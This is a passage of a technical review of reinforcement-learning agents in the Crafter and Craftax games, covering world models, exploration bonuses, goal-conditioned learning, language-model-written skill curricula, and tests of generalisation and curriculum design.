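Dedieu and colleagues also compared the predictions of their world models. The earliest version's predictions broke the game's rules, for example by adding wood to the inventory for no reason or planting a sapling the player didn't have. The final version's errors were mostly events that the rules allow, such as a zombie appearing where there was none in the actual game.

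The 67.4% comes from the first version of the paper. The abstract of the version that Dedieu and colleagues published at the ICML conference gives 69.66%, which is probably the result of a slower variant of the agent. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026) mention a fast and a slow variant in a footnote to *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*. They compare their method with the fast one, at 67.42%, because the slow one takes too much compute to train.

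### Cows that split in two

As a side effect, block teacher forcing can produce inconsistent imagined images. Suppose a cow is about to step left or right with equal probability. The transformer correctly gives each of the two cells a 50% chance of containing a cow. But the agent samples each cell separately, so the imagined image contains two cows a quarter of the time and none another quarter of the time.

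Kim and colleagues correct this with a step they call Identifiable Token Correspondence. It lets each cell of the next image either copy a tile from the previous image or take a new tile sampled from the transformer's predictions. Each option gets a rating:

$$A^{\text{copy}}_{ij} = p_j(u_i) - 0.6\,d_{ij}, \qquad A^{\text{new}}_{j} = \max_k p_j(k) - 0.3$$

Here *p*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ) is the probability the transformer assigns to cell *j* containing the old tile from cell *i*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the two cells. A copy can't travel more than two cells. The program looks for the combination with the highest total rating under two conditions: every cell gets exactly one tile, and every old tile goes to at most one cell. The second condition is meant to prevent a cow, for example, from being copied twice. This is an optimal transport problem. The program keeps the transformer's own predictions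 for the inventory and for the edges of the screen, where new terrain comes into view.

With the new step, the agent reached a return of 72.5% and a score of 35.6% after a million steps. After half a million, its return was 63.1%, compared with 54.3% for Dedieu and colleagues' agent with the same settings. Both agents had a warm-up of only 50,000 steps, so the world model becomes useful sooner than the original warm-up of 200,000 steps suggests.

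However, most of the improvement comes from giving each token separate coordinates for row, column and time, a method Kim and colleagues took from work on video. The earlier transformer numbered all its tokens in a single line, so a cell and the one directly below it were nine places apart, and the same cell in the next image was 82 places away. The new coordinates alone raised the return from 68.6% to 71.9% and the score from 27.2% to 33.9%. The transport step then added 0.6 points to the return and 1.7 to the score. Kim and colleagues call this further gain statistically significant, but the gain in return is smaller than its standard error, which works out at about 0.8.

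The published settings also make it unclear what the transport step does. The penalty is 0.6 for moving a tile by one cell and 0.3 for creating a new one. An exact solution would therefore always create a new tile rather than copy one from a different cell, so copying could only keep tiles where they were. A cow that moved would have to be newly sampled, and the condition on old tiles wouldn't apply to it. The program stops after ten rounds of an approximate method, so it may not behave like the exact solution. Still, setting the distance penalty to zero, which lets tiles move freely within two cells, gave nearly the same return, 72.1%, though a lower score.

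The full method made the world model more accurate. The model predicted every token of the next image correctly in 51.1% of 10,000 test cases, up from 46.9%. In cases where a randomly moving creature was in view, the rate rose from 33.8% to 38.4%. No model could get all of those cases right, because the creature's movements are random.

### Full Craftax at a million steps

In full Craftax, Dedieu and colleagues' world model raised the return from 4.6% to 5.4% of the maximum, and Kim and colleagues reached 7.1%. Both methods work from images.

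Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest of these figures, 7.2%, in *From Observations to Events*. They started from Simulus, an agent with a token-based world model and a return of 6.6%, and trained it to also predict which parts of its observation would change. Their agent receives the map and the player's condition directly rather than from an image, so its narrow lead over Kim's agent doesn't show that its world model is better.

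A million steps is still far too few in the larger game. A return of 7% is about 16 points, less than the 25 points that the 25 basic achievements alone are worth. Agents trained for a billion steps or more earn about 20%.

### Better than people?

In a summary for general readers, Dedieu and colleagues describe their method as "the first to beat human performance on Craftax-classic using limited training data". The claim is true of the return. Their agent's 67.4% is 2.4 points above the published human figure of 65.0%, but this lead means little because the human figure has a standard deviation of 10.5 points. The agent is further ahead of 58.9%, the average return in Hafner's recordings of the 100 human games. The later agent's 72.5% is well above both human figures.

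On score, however, the human players did better, with 50.5% against 27.9% for Dedieu's agent and 35.6% for Kim's. The paper by Dedieu and colleagues acknowledges this, but the summary leaves it out. An agent can easily have a high return and a modest score. For example, one that completed the same 17 achievements in every episode, never completed the other five and always died would have a return of 73% and a score of 34%.

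The discount factor may contribute to this pattern. Both agents use 0.925, so a reward 60 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. This suits the early achievements, which follow one another quickly, but it gives the agents practically no reason to guard a sapling for 600 steps.

On the other hand, the score puts the agents at a disadvantage because it includes their poor first episodes, while the human players had practised before anyone recorded them. The finished agents would score higher on fresh maps, but the published figures don't show whether they would pass the humans' 50.5%.

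Burchi and Timofte's agent, EMERALD, passed the human score on Crafter, reaching 58.1% after ten million training steps, ten times the official budget. It also completed each of the 22 achievements at least once during evaluation.

### How much depends on the tiles?

Dedieu's tokeniser works so well partly because Craftax-Classic draws its world from a small set of square tiles, and the designers built the tile size into the agent. When Dedieu and colleagues used patches of 5 by 5 pixels, which cut across the tiles, the return fell from 67.4% to 57.3%. With patches of 9 by 9, it fell to 45.6%. The model-free agent reached 55.5%, so the 5 by 5 patches removed nearly all of the world model's advantage and the 9 by 9 patches put it well behind, though Dedieu and colleagues call these results competitive. An agent with all the other improvements but neither patches nor the new tokeniser reached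 45.9%, also below the model-free agent.

Some of the evidence from other games comes from similar grids. The method of Dedieu and colleagues also did well in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a board of 10 by 10 cells. Kim and colleagues report that it averaged 94 points in Breakout, against 28 for a model-free agent with five times as much experience. Full Craftax is also made of tiles, but photographs and three-dimensional games are not. Their images would fill the list of patches with views that never recur, since a tree in a three-dimensional game, for example, looks different with every step towards it. Dedieu and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest taking patches from large pretrained vision networks in future.

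The more general ideas are more likely to carry over. Kim and colleagues added their transport step to Simulus, which learns its own visual codes, and tested it on 26 Atari games. Its average score over the middle half of the results rose from 0.99 to 1.09, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. EMERALD describes each image with a learned 4 by 4 grid of codes, which preserves the rough layout of the scene without being given the tile positions. Its success in Crafter suggests that keeping the layout matters more than having the exact tiles, although its larger budget rules out a direct comparison with the million-step agents.

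### From Crafter to Minecraft

Hafner designed Crafter to speed up progress towards Minecraft, and later led the work on Dreamer, the first agent to collect a Minecraft diamond without human demonstrations. The result appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. According to Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, Dreamer received a reward of 1 for each of 12 steps on the way to a diamond, such as making planks, building a furnace and mining iron. The researchers started a new world every 30 minutes. Dreamer needed about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, while an expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes.

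This result is roughly what supporters of Crafter as a benchmark would have hoped for. DreamerV2 did best among the agents Hafner first tested in Crafter, and its successor, DreamerV3, solved the diamond challenge in Minecraft. Both games reward progress along a chain of tools. Hafner told Scientific American that the team had built the algorithm without the diamond challenge in mind.

The more recent Crafter records are weaker evidence. DreamerV3 now has a lower return than even a model-free agent that trains in 15 minutes, but this doesn't mean that agent would find a diamond in Minecraft. Dedieu and Kim both tested their agents on Craftax and MinAtar, and Kim also tested on Atari. Part of their lead over DreamerV3 comes from the tiles, which would not help in a three-dimensional world.

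Minecraft agents have also advanced in a way that Crafter's rules exclude, by learning from recorded gameplay. *Training agents inside of scalable world models* introduced Dreamer 4, which learns most of what it knows about the game from videos that don't record the player's actions. It needs only a small amount of footage with actions to learn what the controls do. It then practises inside its learned model of the game, and has obtained diamonds, a task of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the real game during training. Crafter measures how much an agent can learn from a million steps of its own play, starting from nothing, so it would be a poor test of Dreamer 4's main strength, which is learning without such play.

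## Can agents learn skills without a reward for each milestone?

The longest chain in Crafter has ten achievements, so an agent on its way to a diamond collects nine other rewards first. It never has to discover that a table or a furnace is useful, because the designer already rewards the agent for making each one. Critics can fairly object that the achievements guide the agent through the task step by step. To train an agent for a new task this way, a designer would first have to know the steps and write a reward for each.

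Agents have learned useful skills without a reward for each milestone by rewarding themselves for novelty, practising goals from a long list, or taking tasks from a language model. However, the clearest successes with iron tools and diamonds come from methods that use knowledge of the game from another source.

### Three ways to compute a bonus for novelty

An intrinsic reward is a bonus that the learner computes for itself. Researchers usually multiply this bonus by a weight that sets how much novelty counts, then add it to the game's reward. The methods differ in how they measure novelty.

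**Random network distillation (RND)** uses two networks of the same design. One has random weights that never change, so its output is an arbitrary but fixed function of the observation. The other learns to reproduce that output on the observations the agent meets. The bonus for an observation *o* is the learner's error:

$$b(o) = \lVert f_{\text{learned}}(o) - f_{\text{fixed}}(o) \rVert^2$$

After thousands of views of grassland, the learned network copies the fixed one well on such views, so the bonus is small. The first view of a lava field should produce a large error and therefore a large bonus.

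**The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM)** learns to predict what will happen next, and its bonus is the prediction error. A simple version of this idea has a well-known weakness, the "noisy TV" problem. An agent in front of a screen of random static can never predict the next picture, so it might watch forever. Crafter's cows, which wander at random, could have a similar effect. ICM therefore predicts a list of features φ instead of the raw observation:

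$$b = \lVert \hat{\phi}(o_{t+1}) - \phi(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

A second network learns these features by predicting which action the agent took between two observations. A cow's random step rarely helps predict that action, so the features tend not to encode it.

**Exploration via elliptical episodic bonuses (E3B)** measures novelty within the current episode only. It fits an ellipse around the features of everything the agent has seen since the episode began, and pays for moving outside it:

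$$b_t = \phi(o_t)^{\top} C_{t-1}^{-1}\, \phi(o_t), \qquad C_{t-1} = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} \phi(o_i)\,\phi(o_i)^{\top}$$

The matrix *C* records which features have appeared, and λ is a small constant. In the simplest case, each kind of scene has its own feature, and the bonus becomes 1/(*n* + λ), where *n* is the number of earlier visits. With λ = 0.1, the bonus is 10 for the first visit, 0.91 for the second and 0.48 for the third. The count resets at the start of each episode.

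### Why the bonuses did not help in Craftax

In 2024, Matthews and colleagues added each of these bonuses to PPO and trained ten agents per method on full Craftax for a billion steps. None of the bonuses raised the return, and E3B lowered it significantly. When agents trained for a million steps instead, all the methods did about equally well.

E3B's agents had a lower return than recurrent PPO's, which had the highest, but they ate plants more often than any others, while recurrent PPO's agents ignored plants. Eating a plant is worth only one of Craftax's 226 points, so it adds little to the return. Matthews and colleagues take this result as a sign that E3B's exploration bonus led agents to explore different parts of the game. They explain the lower return by saying that the game's own rewards are frequent enough to learn from, so a bonus mainly distracts the agent.

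A later experiment fits the first half of this explanation. The *SCALAR* paper by Zabounidis and colleagues compares PPO without memory to the same agent with an RND bonus, both after a billion steps. The bonus made little difference. In Craftax-Classic, the agent with the bonus collected diamonds about one percentage point less often and ate plants two points less often. In full Craftax, it entered the dungeon about one point more often.

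Frequent rewards can't be the whole explanation, though. Rewards become rare below the first dungeon floor, where an exploration bonus should help most, but the agents with bonuses didn't get there either. One likely reason is that agents must kill eight creatures before they can go down. A bonus for unfamiliar sights may lead an agent to the creatures, but it does little to teach the agent how to kill them. Random maps may also make the bonus less informative, since almost every view differs in some detail from all earlier ones.

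### Learning with no game reward at all

If the game's reward makes the exploration bonus redundant, a fairer test is to remove that reward and see which achievements the agent still completes. In Hafner's first attempts in 2021, RND and the world-model method Plan2Explore hardly beat random actions in a million steps.

In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) had more success with C-TeC, which rewards the agent for reaching situations from which the future is hard to predict.

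C-TeC trains two networks on recorded play. The first turns a situation *s* and an action *a* into a list of numbers φ(*s*, *a*), and the second turns a later situation *s*′ into a list ψ(*s*′). Training pulls the two lists together when *s*′ really did follow *s* in the same episode, and pushes them apart when *s*′ comes from some other recording. Researchers call this contrastive learning. Afterwards, the distance between the lists is small for likely futures and large for unlikely ones. The bonus is the average distance to what actually followed:

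$$b(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(s') \rVert\right]$$

If the networks learned the true probabilities, this bonus would be equivalent to

$$H(s' \mid s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log p(s')\right]$$

The first term, the entropy, is high when many different futures are possible. The second is high when those futures consist of situations common in the agent's past experience. The bonus thus favours places from which the agent could reach many familiar situations, unlike a bonus for situations it has never seen.

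Random noise doesn't help the networks distinguish one future from another, so they learn to ignore it. Mohamed and colleagues added a noisy screen to a 256-by-256 grid world, and their agent still explored the whole grid. Unlike the bonuses of RND and ICM, this bonus also doesn't eventually fade to zero as the world becomes familiar.

In Craftax-Classic, the researchers trained PPO with recurrent memory on the C-TeC bonus alone for a billion steps. C-TeC's summed success rate across all achievements was higher than that of RND, ICM, E3B or random play. The training budget was a thousand times Hafner's, so the method doesn't account for all the progress since 2021. The comparison with the other bonuses is better evidence for the method because they had the same budget.

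In the original Crafter without game rewards, C-TeC also clearly outperformed ETD, a recent competing method that rewards the agent for reaching situations many steps away from everything earlier in the episode. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small branching maze, where the first fork is easy to pass but getting past the second usually takes several attempts. The C-TeC agent stays at the second fork, from which several futures are open, while the ETD agent goes to the deepest point and stays there. The researchers suggest that looking forward, as C-TeC does, better captures the long-term value of a situation.

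That explanation is less convincing for Craftax-Classic, where each further step into the future counts only 30% as much as the one before. The bonus therefore depends little on anything beyond the next two or three steps. Any longer horizon has to come from PPO, which adds up the bonuses over time. The Crafter comparison may also favour C-TeC somewhat, because the researchers tried several configurations of their own method but ran ETD with its published settings.

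### Practising hundreds of goals at once

A novelty bonus trains an agent to explore, but users can't direct that agent to a specific task, such as fetching coal. A goal-conditioned agent receives a goal along with its observation and earns a reward only for reaching that goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) adapts Craftax to test such agents, defining 136 goals for Craftax-Classic and 512 for the full game.

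Each goal is a condition that a program can check from the observation, such as holding exactly four pieces of wood, having a cow directly to the left, owning a stone pickaxe, or being on floor 5. The goals have no order and no points, and many are mutually exclusive. When the agent reaches its goal, it immediately gets a new one and continues from where it stands.

Most attempts fail, especially early on, and an ordinary goal-conditioned agent learns little from failure. Suppose the agent has to find iron, but wanders past a lake and dies. The episode contains no success for the goal "find iron", but it is a good example for the goal "stand next to water". The established remedy, hindsight experience replay, relabels an episode with a goal that the agent happened to reach. Relabelling every step with all 512 goals would teach the agent far more, but takes too long.

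Matthews and colleagues avoid the relabelling with a network that doesn't receive a goal at all. Instead, it outputs the value of every action for every goal, which in full Craftax means 512 × 43, or 22,016 numbers. They call the method LEO, for "learning everything all at once". If the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and arrives in *s*′, one update reduces the errors for all the goals *g* together:

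$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{g} \left( R_g(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s',a') - Q_g(s,a) \right)^2$$

*R*ᵍ(*s*′) is 1 if the new situation satisfies goal *g* and 0 otherwise. *Q*ᵍ(*s*, *a*) estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how soon and how reliably the action leads to the goal. To pursue a goal, the agent takes the action with the highest value for that goal. Training on all 512 goals is only 34% slower than training on one. Relabelling would be 264 times slower than LEO.

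However, the network has to estimate values for every goal before the agent uses those for one, so its estimates are rough. LEO did better than ordinary agents on many hard goals, but often worse on easy ones. The researchers therefore also trained a second network that receives the chosen goal as an input and only has to estimate values for that goal. In one version of this combination, Dual LEO, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' values, with 30% from LEO and 70% from the second network.

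For example, when an agent starts learning to collect coal in full Craftax, the second network has seen no successes and values every action at close to zero, so LEO's rough estimates determine the agent's actions. These estimates are good enough for the agent to reach coal occasionally. The second network learns from those successes and eventually becomes much better at the task than LEO. When the second network was trained alone, it never collected coal.

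The table gives success rates, in percent, after a billion steps for the version of Dual LEO just described. Another version, in which LEO's choices guide a PPO agent, did better on average in both games.

| Goal | Craftax-Classic | Full Craftax |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hold one piece of wood | 100 | 100 |
| Hold nine stones | 99 | 91 |
| Own a stone pickaxe | 91 | 87 |
| Hold one piece of coal | 98 | 57 |
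| Hold five pieces of coal | 41 | 0 |
| Stand next to iron | 95–96 | 22–24 |
| Hold one piece of iron | 0 | 1 |
| Own an iron pickaxe | 0 | 0 |
| Stand next to a diamond | 34–36 | 1–2 |
| Stand next to a ripe plant | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the dungeon | – | 20 |
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | – | 0 |

In Craftax-Classic, the agent had a 0% success rate at collecting iron, although on request it made a stone pickaxe in 91% of attempts and walked up to iron in at least 95%. Collecting iron requires doing both in succession and then using the pickaxe, and the agent didn't learn the combination. Naderi's PPO agent, which earned a reward for each achievement, collected iron in 93% of episodes after the same number of steps.

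The training procedure may contribute to this. The researchers drew only from goals the agent had already reached, perhaps by accident, so an agent that had never held iron would never get iron as a goal. Without this restriction, every method did worse in full Craftax because the agents spent much of their time on goals far out of reach.

Training on more goals can help with some skills. The researchers trained agents on random selections from the 512 goals. As the selection grew, ordinary PPO's average success fell steadily, while LEO's levelled off at around 150 goals. Success at making a stone pickaxe improved with more goals, probably because some of the added goals were intermediate steps towards it. The list therefore still provides some of the help that achievements do. People wrote it and included every tool on the way to a diamond, but it doesn't mark which goals matter or which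 come first.

### Language models that set the tasks

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft, so it can predict that wood comes before stone. Two systems that *CODE-SHARP* describes as its predecessors used such predictions to choose what an agent should practise.

ELLM (2023) prompts a language model with a written description of the current situation to get sensible goals. If one of the goals is to chop a tree and the agent does so, it earns a reward based on how closely a description of the event matches the goal. OMNI (2024) prompts a language model with the tasks the agent can and cannot yet do, to get new ones that would be both interesting and learnable. Both methods depend on people to connect words with the game, by writing the program that describes Crafter's situations for ELLM and defining the object checks from which OMNI builds its tasks.

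#### SCALAR: a plan that learns from successful runs

In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis and colleagues give a language model the game's manual and have it divide a task, such as collecting a diamond, into skills. For each skill, the model writes what the player needs beforehand, what the player gains and what the skill uses up. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the player needs wood, stone and a table nearby. The model also writes a short program that checks whether the skill succeeded and another that computes the reward. The reward can include a small bonus for each step towards the table.

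A conventional planning program then puts the skills in order, and PPO learns to carry them out. The skills share the network's first layer, but each has its own final layers. Once a skill succeeds 30% of the time, training moves on to the next, while the earlier skills continue to learn. Each skill's training also depends on how well the next skill does. If the player collects iron but ends up badly hurt beside a monster, the next skill does poorly, and the iron-collecting skill learns to avoid that situation.

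The language model's first plan mistakenly called for 19 pieces of wood, 11 stones and three pieces of iron to get a diamond, apparently based on its knowledge of Minecraft, where an iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron. Once the agent has succeeded a few times, the system shows the language model records of up to ten successful runs and asks it to revise the requirements. The records must cover the whole run, not just the start and end, because the agent may have picked up a missing piece of iron on the way. After three such corrections, the plan called for nine pieces of wood, five stones and one piece of iron. The recipes need only five pieces of wood, so the corrected plan may still have been somewhat wasteful, or it may have allowed for extra tables.

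The table gives success rates in percent after a billion steps. The first column shows the best result from six standard agents, and the best agent is not the same in every row. The last two columns show results for SCALAR with parts removed one after the other.

| Task | Best standard agent | SCALAR | Without saved states | Also without corrections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Craftax-Classic* | | | | |
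| Collect diamond | 46.9 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 67.3 |
| Eat plant | 55.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 0.0 |
| *Full Craftax* | | | | |
| Enter dungeon | 96.5 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 22.9 |
| Open ladder to mines | 1.9 | 35.0 | 11.5 | 0.4 |
| Enter mines | 0.0 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Corrections mattered most for eating plants. The manual doesn't mention that the player has to survive about 600 steps while the plant ripens, and the language model recognised this only from successful runs. For the mines, only 1.3 points of the rise from 0% to 9% came from the corrections, according to Zabounidis and colleagues' own results, although they credit the corrections with all of it. The rest came from the saved states, which let training restart just before the skill being trained.

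The corrections also work after training. When the researchers changed the wood required for a table from two pieces to three, SCALAR's success rate at collecting diamonds fell from 88% to 0.7%. It returned to 87% after the language model examined new runs and revised the plan.

The comparison with standard agents is uneven because SCALAR trains for one chosen target at a time, while the standard agents were learning all the achievements at once. The SCALAR agent that collected diamonds in 88% of episodes almost never made a sword. In full Craftax, SCALAR's agent skipped fights on the surface because the plan didn't require them, which probably left it less prepared for the dungeon. The curriculum of Zhu and colleagues later surpassed SCALAR at reaching the mines, bringing agents there in 26% of episodes, though with twice as much training.

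#### CODE-SHARP: skills built on earlier skills

SCALAR still needs a person to choose the target. In *CODE-SHARP*, the language model invents the skills too, and keeps adding them to a collection. It reads the game's source code and the existing skills, then writes each new skill as a short Python program. The program contains a test for success and a list of conditions, each paired with an older skill to use if the condition isn't met.

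Suppose the agent's task is to make a stone pickaxe. The program checks for wood, then for stone. If the player has wood but no stone, it passes control to the skill for mining stone. That skill checks for a wooden pickaxe and, if there isn't one, passes control to the skill for making it. The search ends at the first skill whose conditions all hold. The agent receives that skill's name in numerical form, and a reward if it completes the skill. The program repeats this check at every step, so the agent only has to learn the new behaviour that each skill adds. A single network learns all the skills with PPO, and the language model isn't used during play.

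A language model first rejects skill programs that are incorrect, too hard or too similar to existing ones. A copy of the agent then practises each remaining skill, which enters the collection only if the success rate rises by at least five percentage points. Later, the language model proposes changes to skills that often fail, such as adding a missing condition or choosing a better prerequisite. The changed program replaces the old one if the trained agent does better with it. This test needs no new training, because only the order of the skills has changed.

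In Craftax-Classic, the agents trained for 100 million steps. To test them, the researchers matched each of the game's achievements to the invented skill whose name was closest in meaning. CODE-SHARP's median success was about six times that of ELLM and OMNI, and only its agents could make iron tools and mine diamonds.

In full Craftax, with 20 times as much training, the system built up about 90 skills on average. Its agent then attempted four long tasks without further training and matched or outperformed agents trained on the game's own rewards. This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent can learn without the designers' milestones, although a language model wrote new ones to replace them.

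### How much does each method already know?

| Method | What it receives about the game, besides observations |
|---|---|
| RND, ICM, E3B, C-TeC | Nothing |
| Dual LEO | A list of 136 or 512 goals, with a test for each |
| ELLM | Hand-made descriptions of situations and events; a language model's general knowledge |
| OMNI | Hand-made checks for objects and their states; a language model's general knowledge |
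| SCALAR | The manual, a fixed vocabulary for the game's state and a target; a language model's general knowledge |
| CODE-SHARP | The source code, broad categories of skill and a program template; a language model's general knowledge |

Even the methods in the first row usually get some help in Craftax, because symbolic observations label which cells are trees and which are stone.

The source code helps a great deal because it contains every recipe. An agent that explores by itself has to discover that a furnace takes stone, while CODE-SHARP's language model can read this in the code. CODE-SHARP's agent still has to learn to find the stone, reach it and stay alive, and PPO spends most of its training on these tasks. CODE-SHARP therefore tests whether an agent can acquire skills from a description of the rules, while C-TeC tests whether an agent can find out what is possible without one.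 *CODE-SHARP* leaves SCALAR out of its comparisons because SCALAR needs someone to specify a goal.

CODE-SHARP can also work without the environment's source code. In AI2-THOR, a realistic three-dimensional simulation of a household, the language model received only the initial state of the rooms. The agents reached a median success of 66.7% across 98 achievements, against 0% for both ELLM and OMNI. But language models have at least as much general knowledge of kitchens and living rooms as of Minecraft, and this may have made up for much of the missing code.

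## Do agents generalise to new worlds and changed rules?

Agents trained in Crafter and Craftax cope well with maps they have never seen, because every training episode takes place on a new map. They do worse when familiar objects change colour, or when resources are scarcer and enemies more common than in training. There is little evidence on whether they can work out a new rule while they play.

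### Four things that can change

"Generalisation" can mean any of four things in these games:

- The map is new, but the usual generator built it. The lake has moved, and everything works as before.
- The maps come from a different distribution, for example one with far fewer trees and many more zombies.
- Familiar objects look different, or a variant that was rare in training becomes common.
- The rules differ from one episode to the next, so the agent has to discover them during play.

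The standard benchmarks test agents almost entirely on new maps from the same generator used in training. Crafter's official score is calculated from the training episodes, each of which has a new map. In Craftax, the random training levels and the test levels come from the same distribution, as Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) note in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

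Researchers can make the map test stricter by limiting the number of training maps. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) uses an extreme version, training agents on a single fixed Crafter map before moving them to random ones.

Tasks can also be new while the world and its rules stay the same. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026), for example, compiled programs completed 71.3% of unseen task sequences under unchanged rules. A separate question is whether an agent in a new situation still pursues the goal its designers intended.

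### Crafter with new colours and numbers

*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game Crafter* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reported the first systematic test of altered Crafter worlds. The researchers made four colour variants, including the original, of trees, cows, stones, zombies, skeletons and a sixth object, listed as coal in one part of the paper and iron in another. During training, between 25% and 100% of these objects had their original colours. In the test, none did, and the other three variants appeared equally often.

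The researchers compared conventional image networks with two "object-centric" designs, which divide the image into square patches and learn which ones matter. In the self-attention version, the network computes a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ from each patch *i*, and compares the keys with a learned query *q*. In simplified form, the output *z* is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad z = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

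where *d* is the length of the vectors. A patch whose key matches the query gets a large weight *w*ᵢ and has more influence on the next action. The weights also let a researcher see what the agent is responding to. In one recorded fight, the weight on a zombie grew as it came closer. The hope was that a network that treats the zombie as a separate thing would cope better when the rest of the scene changed.

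The term "object-centric" is slightly too strong, because the other design, which uses cross-attention, scored best with patches 16 pixels wide, each covering about five map cells.

All agents trained with PPO for a million steps, with ten runs per design. The table gives their Crafter scores, in percent, in the training world, then in the test world.

| Original colours in training | Conventional, no memory | Conventional, with memory | Object-centric (self-attention) |
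|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 10.7 → 11.0 | 11.5 → 11.6 | 9.7 → 9.7 |
| 76% | 11.5 → 10.5 | 11.6 → 10.7 | 9.8 → 9.2 |
| 94% | 12.0 → 9.2 | 11.7 → 9.8 | 10.5 → 9.9 |
| 97% | 11.8 → 7.7 | 12.0 → 8.6 | 10.3 → 9.3 |
| 100% | 11.8 → 7.7 | 11.9 → 6.8 | 11.1 → 8.0 |

When each new colour made up only 1% of the objects in training, the object-centric agent lost one point and the conventional agents lost more than three. When the new colours did not appear in training at all, it led the memoryless network by 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. The object-centric design therefore seems to help an agent learn from a few examples of a new colour more than it helps with colours the agent has never seen.

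Stanić and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they say that agents facing only unfamiliar colours rely on pure chance or on objects that haven't changed, such as water. An agent that drank, collected a sapling, planted it and woke up in 90% of its episodes, and did nothing else, would score only 1.3%. These agents score 7% or 8%, so they must still unlock many other achievements at least occasionally.

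In a second set of worlds, the researchers changed the number of objects. An ordinary map has about 189 trees, 26 cows and 15 zombies. The richest version has 764 trees, 100 cows and 3 zombies, and the harshest has 52 trees, 6 cows and 60 zombies. Coal and skeletons change in the same way.

| Trained in | Tested in | Conventional, no memory | Object-centric (self-attention) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rich (×2) | Ordinary | 13.7 → 12.1 | 15.0 → 13.0 |
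| Rich (×4) | Ordinary | 14.5 → 9.8 | 18.6 → 12.8 |
| Ordinary | Rich (×4) | 11.2 → 12.5 | 11.5 → 12.9 |
| Rich (×2) | Harsh (×2) | 13.3 → 8.1 | 15.4 → 10.5 |
| Rich (×4) | Harsh (×4) | 15.4 → 3.3 | 17.8 → 4.9 |

The object-centric agent had the highest test score in seven of the eight pairs of worlds, but it had usually scored higher in training too. Averaged over all eight pairs, it kept 77% of its training score, and the conventional agent in the table kept 78%. The object-centric agent therefore generalised no better than the conventional one, although it played better in these worlds.

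The drop from 17.8% to 4.9% in the harshest world is also hard to interpret, because it reflects both a failure to generalise and a harder game. With 60 zombies and six cows, any agent would probably do badly, and the researchers didn't train one there for comparison.

The most useful result may be that training in a different world can prepare an agent better than training in the test world itself. When tested in ordinary Crafter, object-centric agents that had trained in either of the rich worlds scored about 13%, while those that had trained in ordinary Crafter scored 11.1%. With more wood and fewer zombies, an agent presumably survives longer during training and gets more practice at the later steps.

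Later work on changed appearance lets the agent explore the altered game first. *Online Prototype Alignment for Few-shot Policy Transfer* (2023) redraws six kinds of Crafter object with icons from NetHack. A separate exploring policy tries out the unfamiliar objects over four episodes, and the method matches each one to a known object by how it behaves. The method transferred the original policy better than two competing methods that learned from half a million steps in the redrawn game. However, the exploring policy's training focused on the objects that had changed, which made the test easier in one respect.

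The altered worlds haven't become a standard test. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025), for example, uses two agents from Stanić and colleagues as baselines but quotes only their scores in ordinary Crafter.

### Choosing the training maps by regret

In unsupervised environment design, a second algorithm, often called the teacher, picks or creates training levels to suit the agent. In Craftax, a level is usually one particular world.

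The classic criterion is regret, the gap between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own. If *J*(π, λ) is the expected return of policy π on level λ, and π\* is the best policy for that level, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi^*, \lambda) - J(\pi, \lambda)$$

Regret is the gap between the best policy's return and the agent's. It is zero on levels the agent has mastered and on impossible levels, where even the best policy fails. A teacher that selects levels for high regret therefore avoids both, whereas one that selected for low returns would choose impossible levels.

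Nobody knows the best policy for a random Craftax world, so researchers estimate regret, the gap between that policy's return and the agent's. MaxMC compares the highest return the agent has achieved in that world with its critic's predictions. Positive value loss measures how often and by how much outcomes are better than the critic predicted.

Even when regret is computed exactly, the teacher may keep choosing a level from which the agent can learn nothing more. The best policy for one particular map can go straight to a diamond that is off the screen, while an agent new to the map has to search for it, so part of the regret never goes away.

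Some newer methods therefore use learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability *p*, the level's learnability is *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always fails or always succeeds. This measure suits tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't. For games with many rewards, such as Craftax, Monette and colleagues multiply the spread of the agent's returns on a level by a factor that favours levels where the average return is typical.

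**Prioritised level replay (PLR)** keeps a store of useful levels. At each round it randomly does one of two things. It may generate new levels, let the agent play them and store those with high estimated regret, or it may train the agent on levels from the store. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the rule for picking a stored level *i*:

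$$P_i = (1-\tau)\,\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \tau\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

Rank 1 is the level with the highest regret, *c* is the current count of samples and *C*ᵢ is the count when level *i* last came up. The first term favours high regret, and the second favours levels that the agent hasn't played recently, because their scores may be out of date. The setting τ balances the two, and β controls how strongly rank matters. With four stored levels, τ = 0 and β = 1, the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%.

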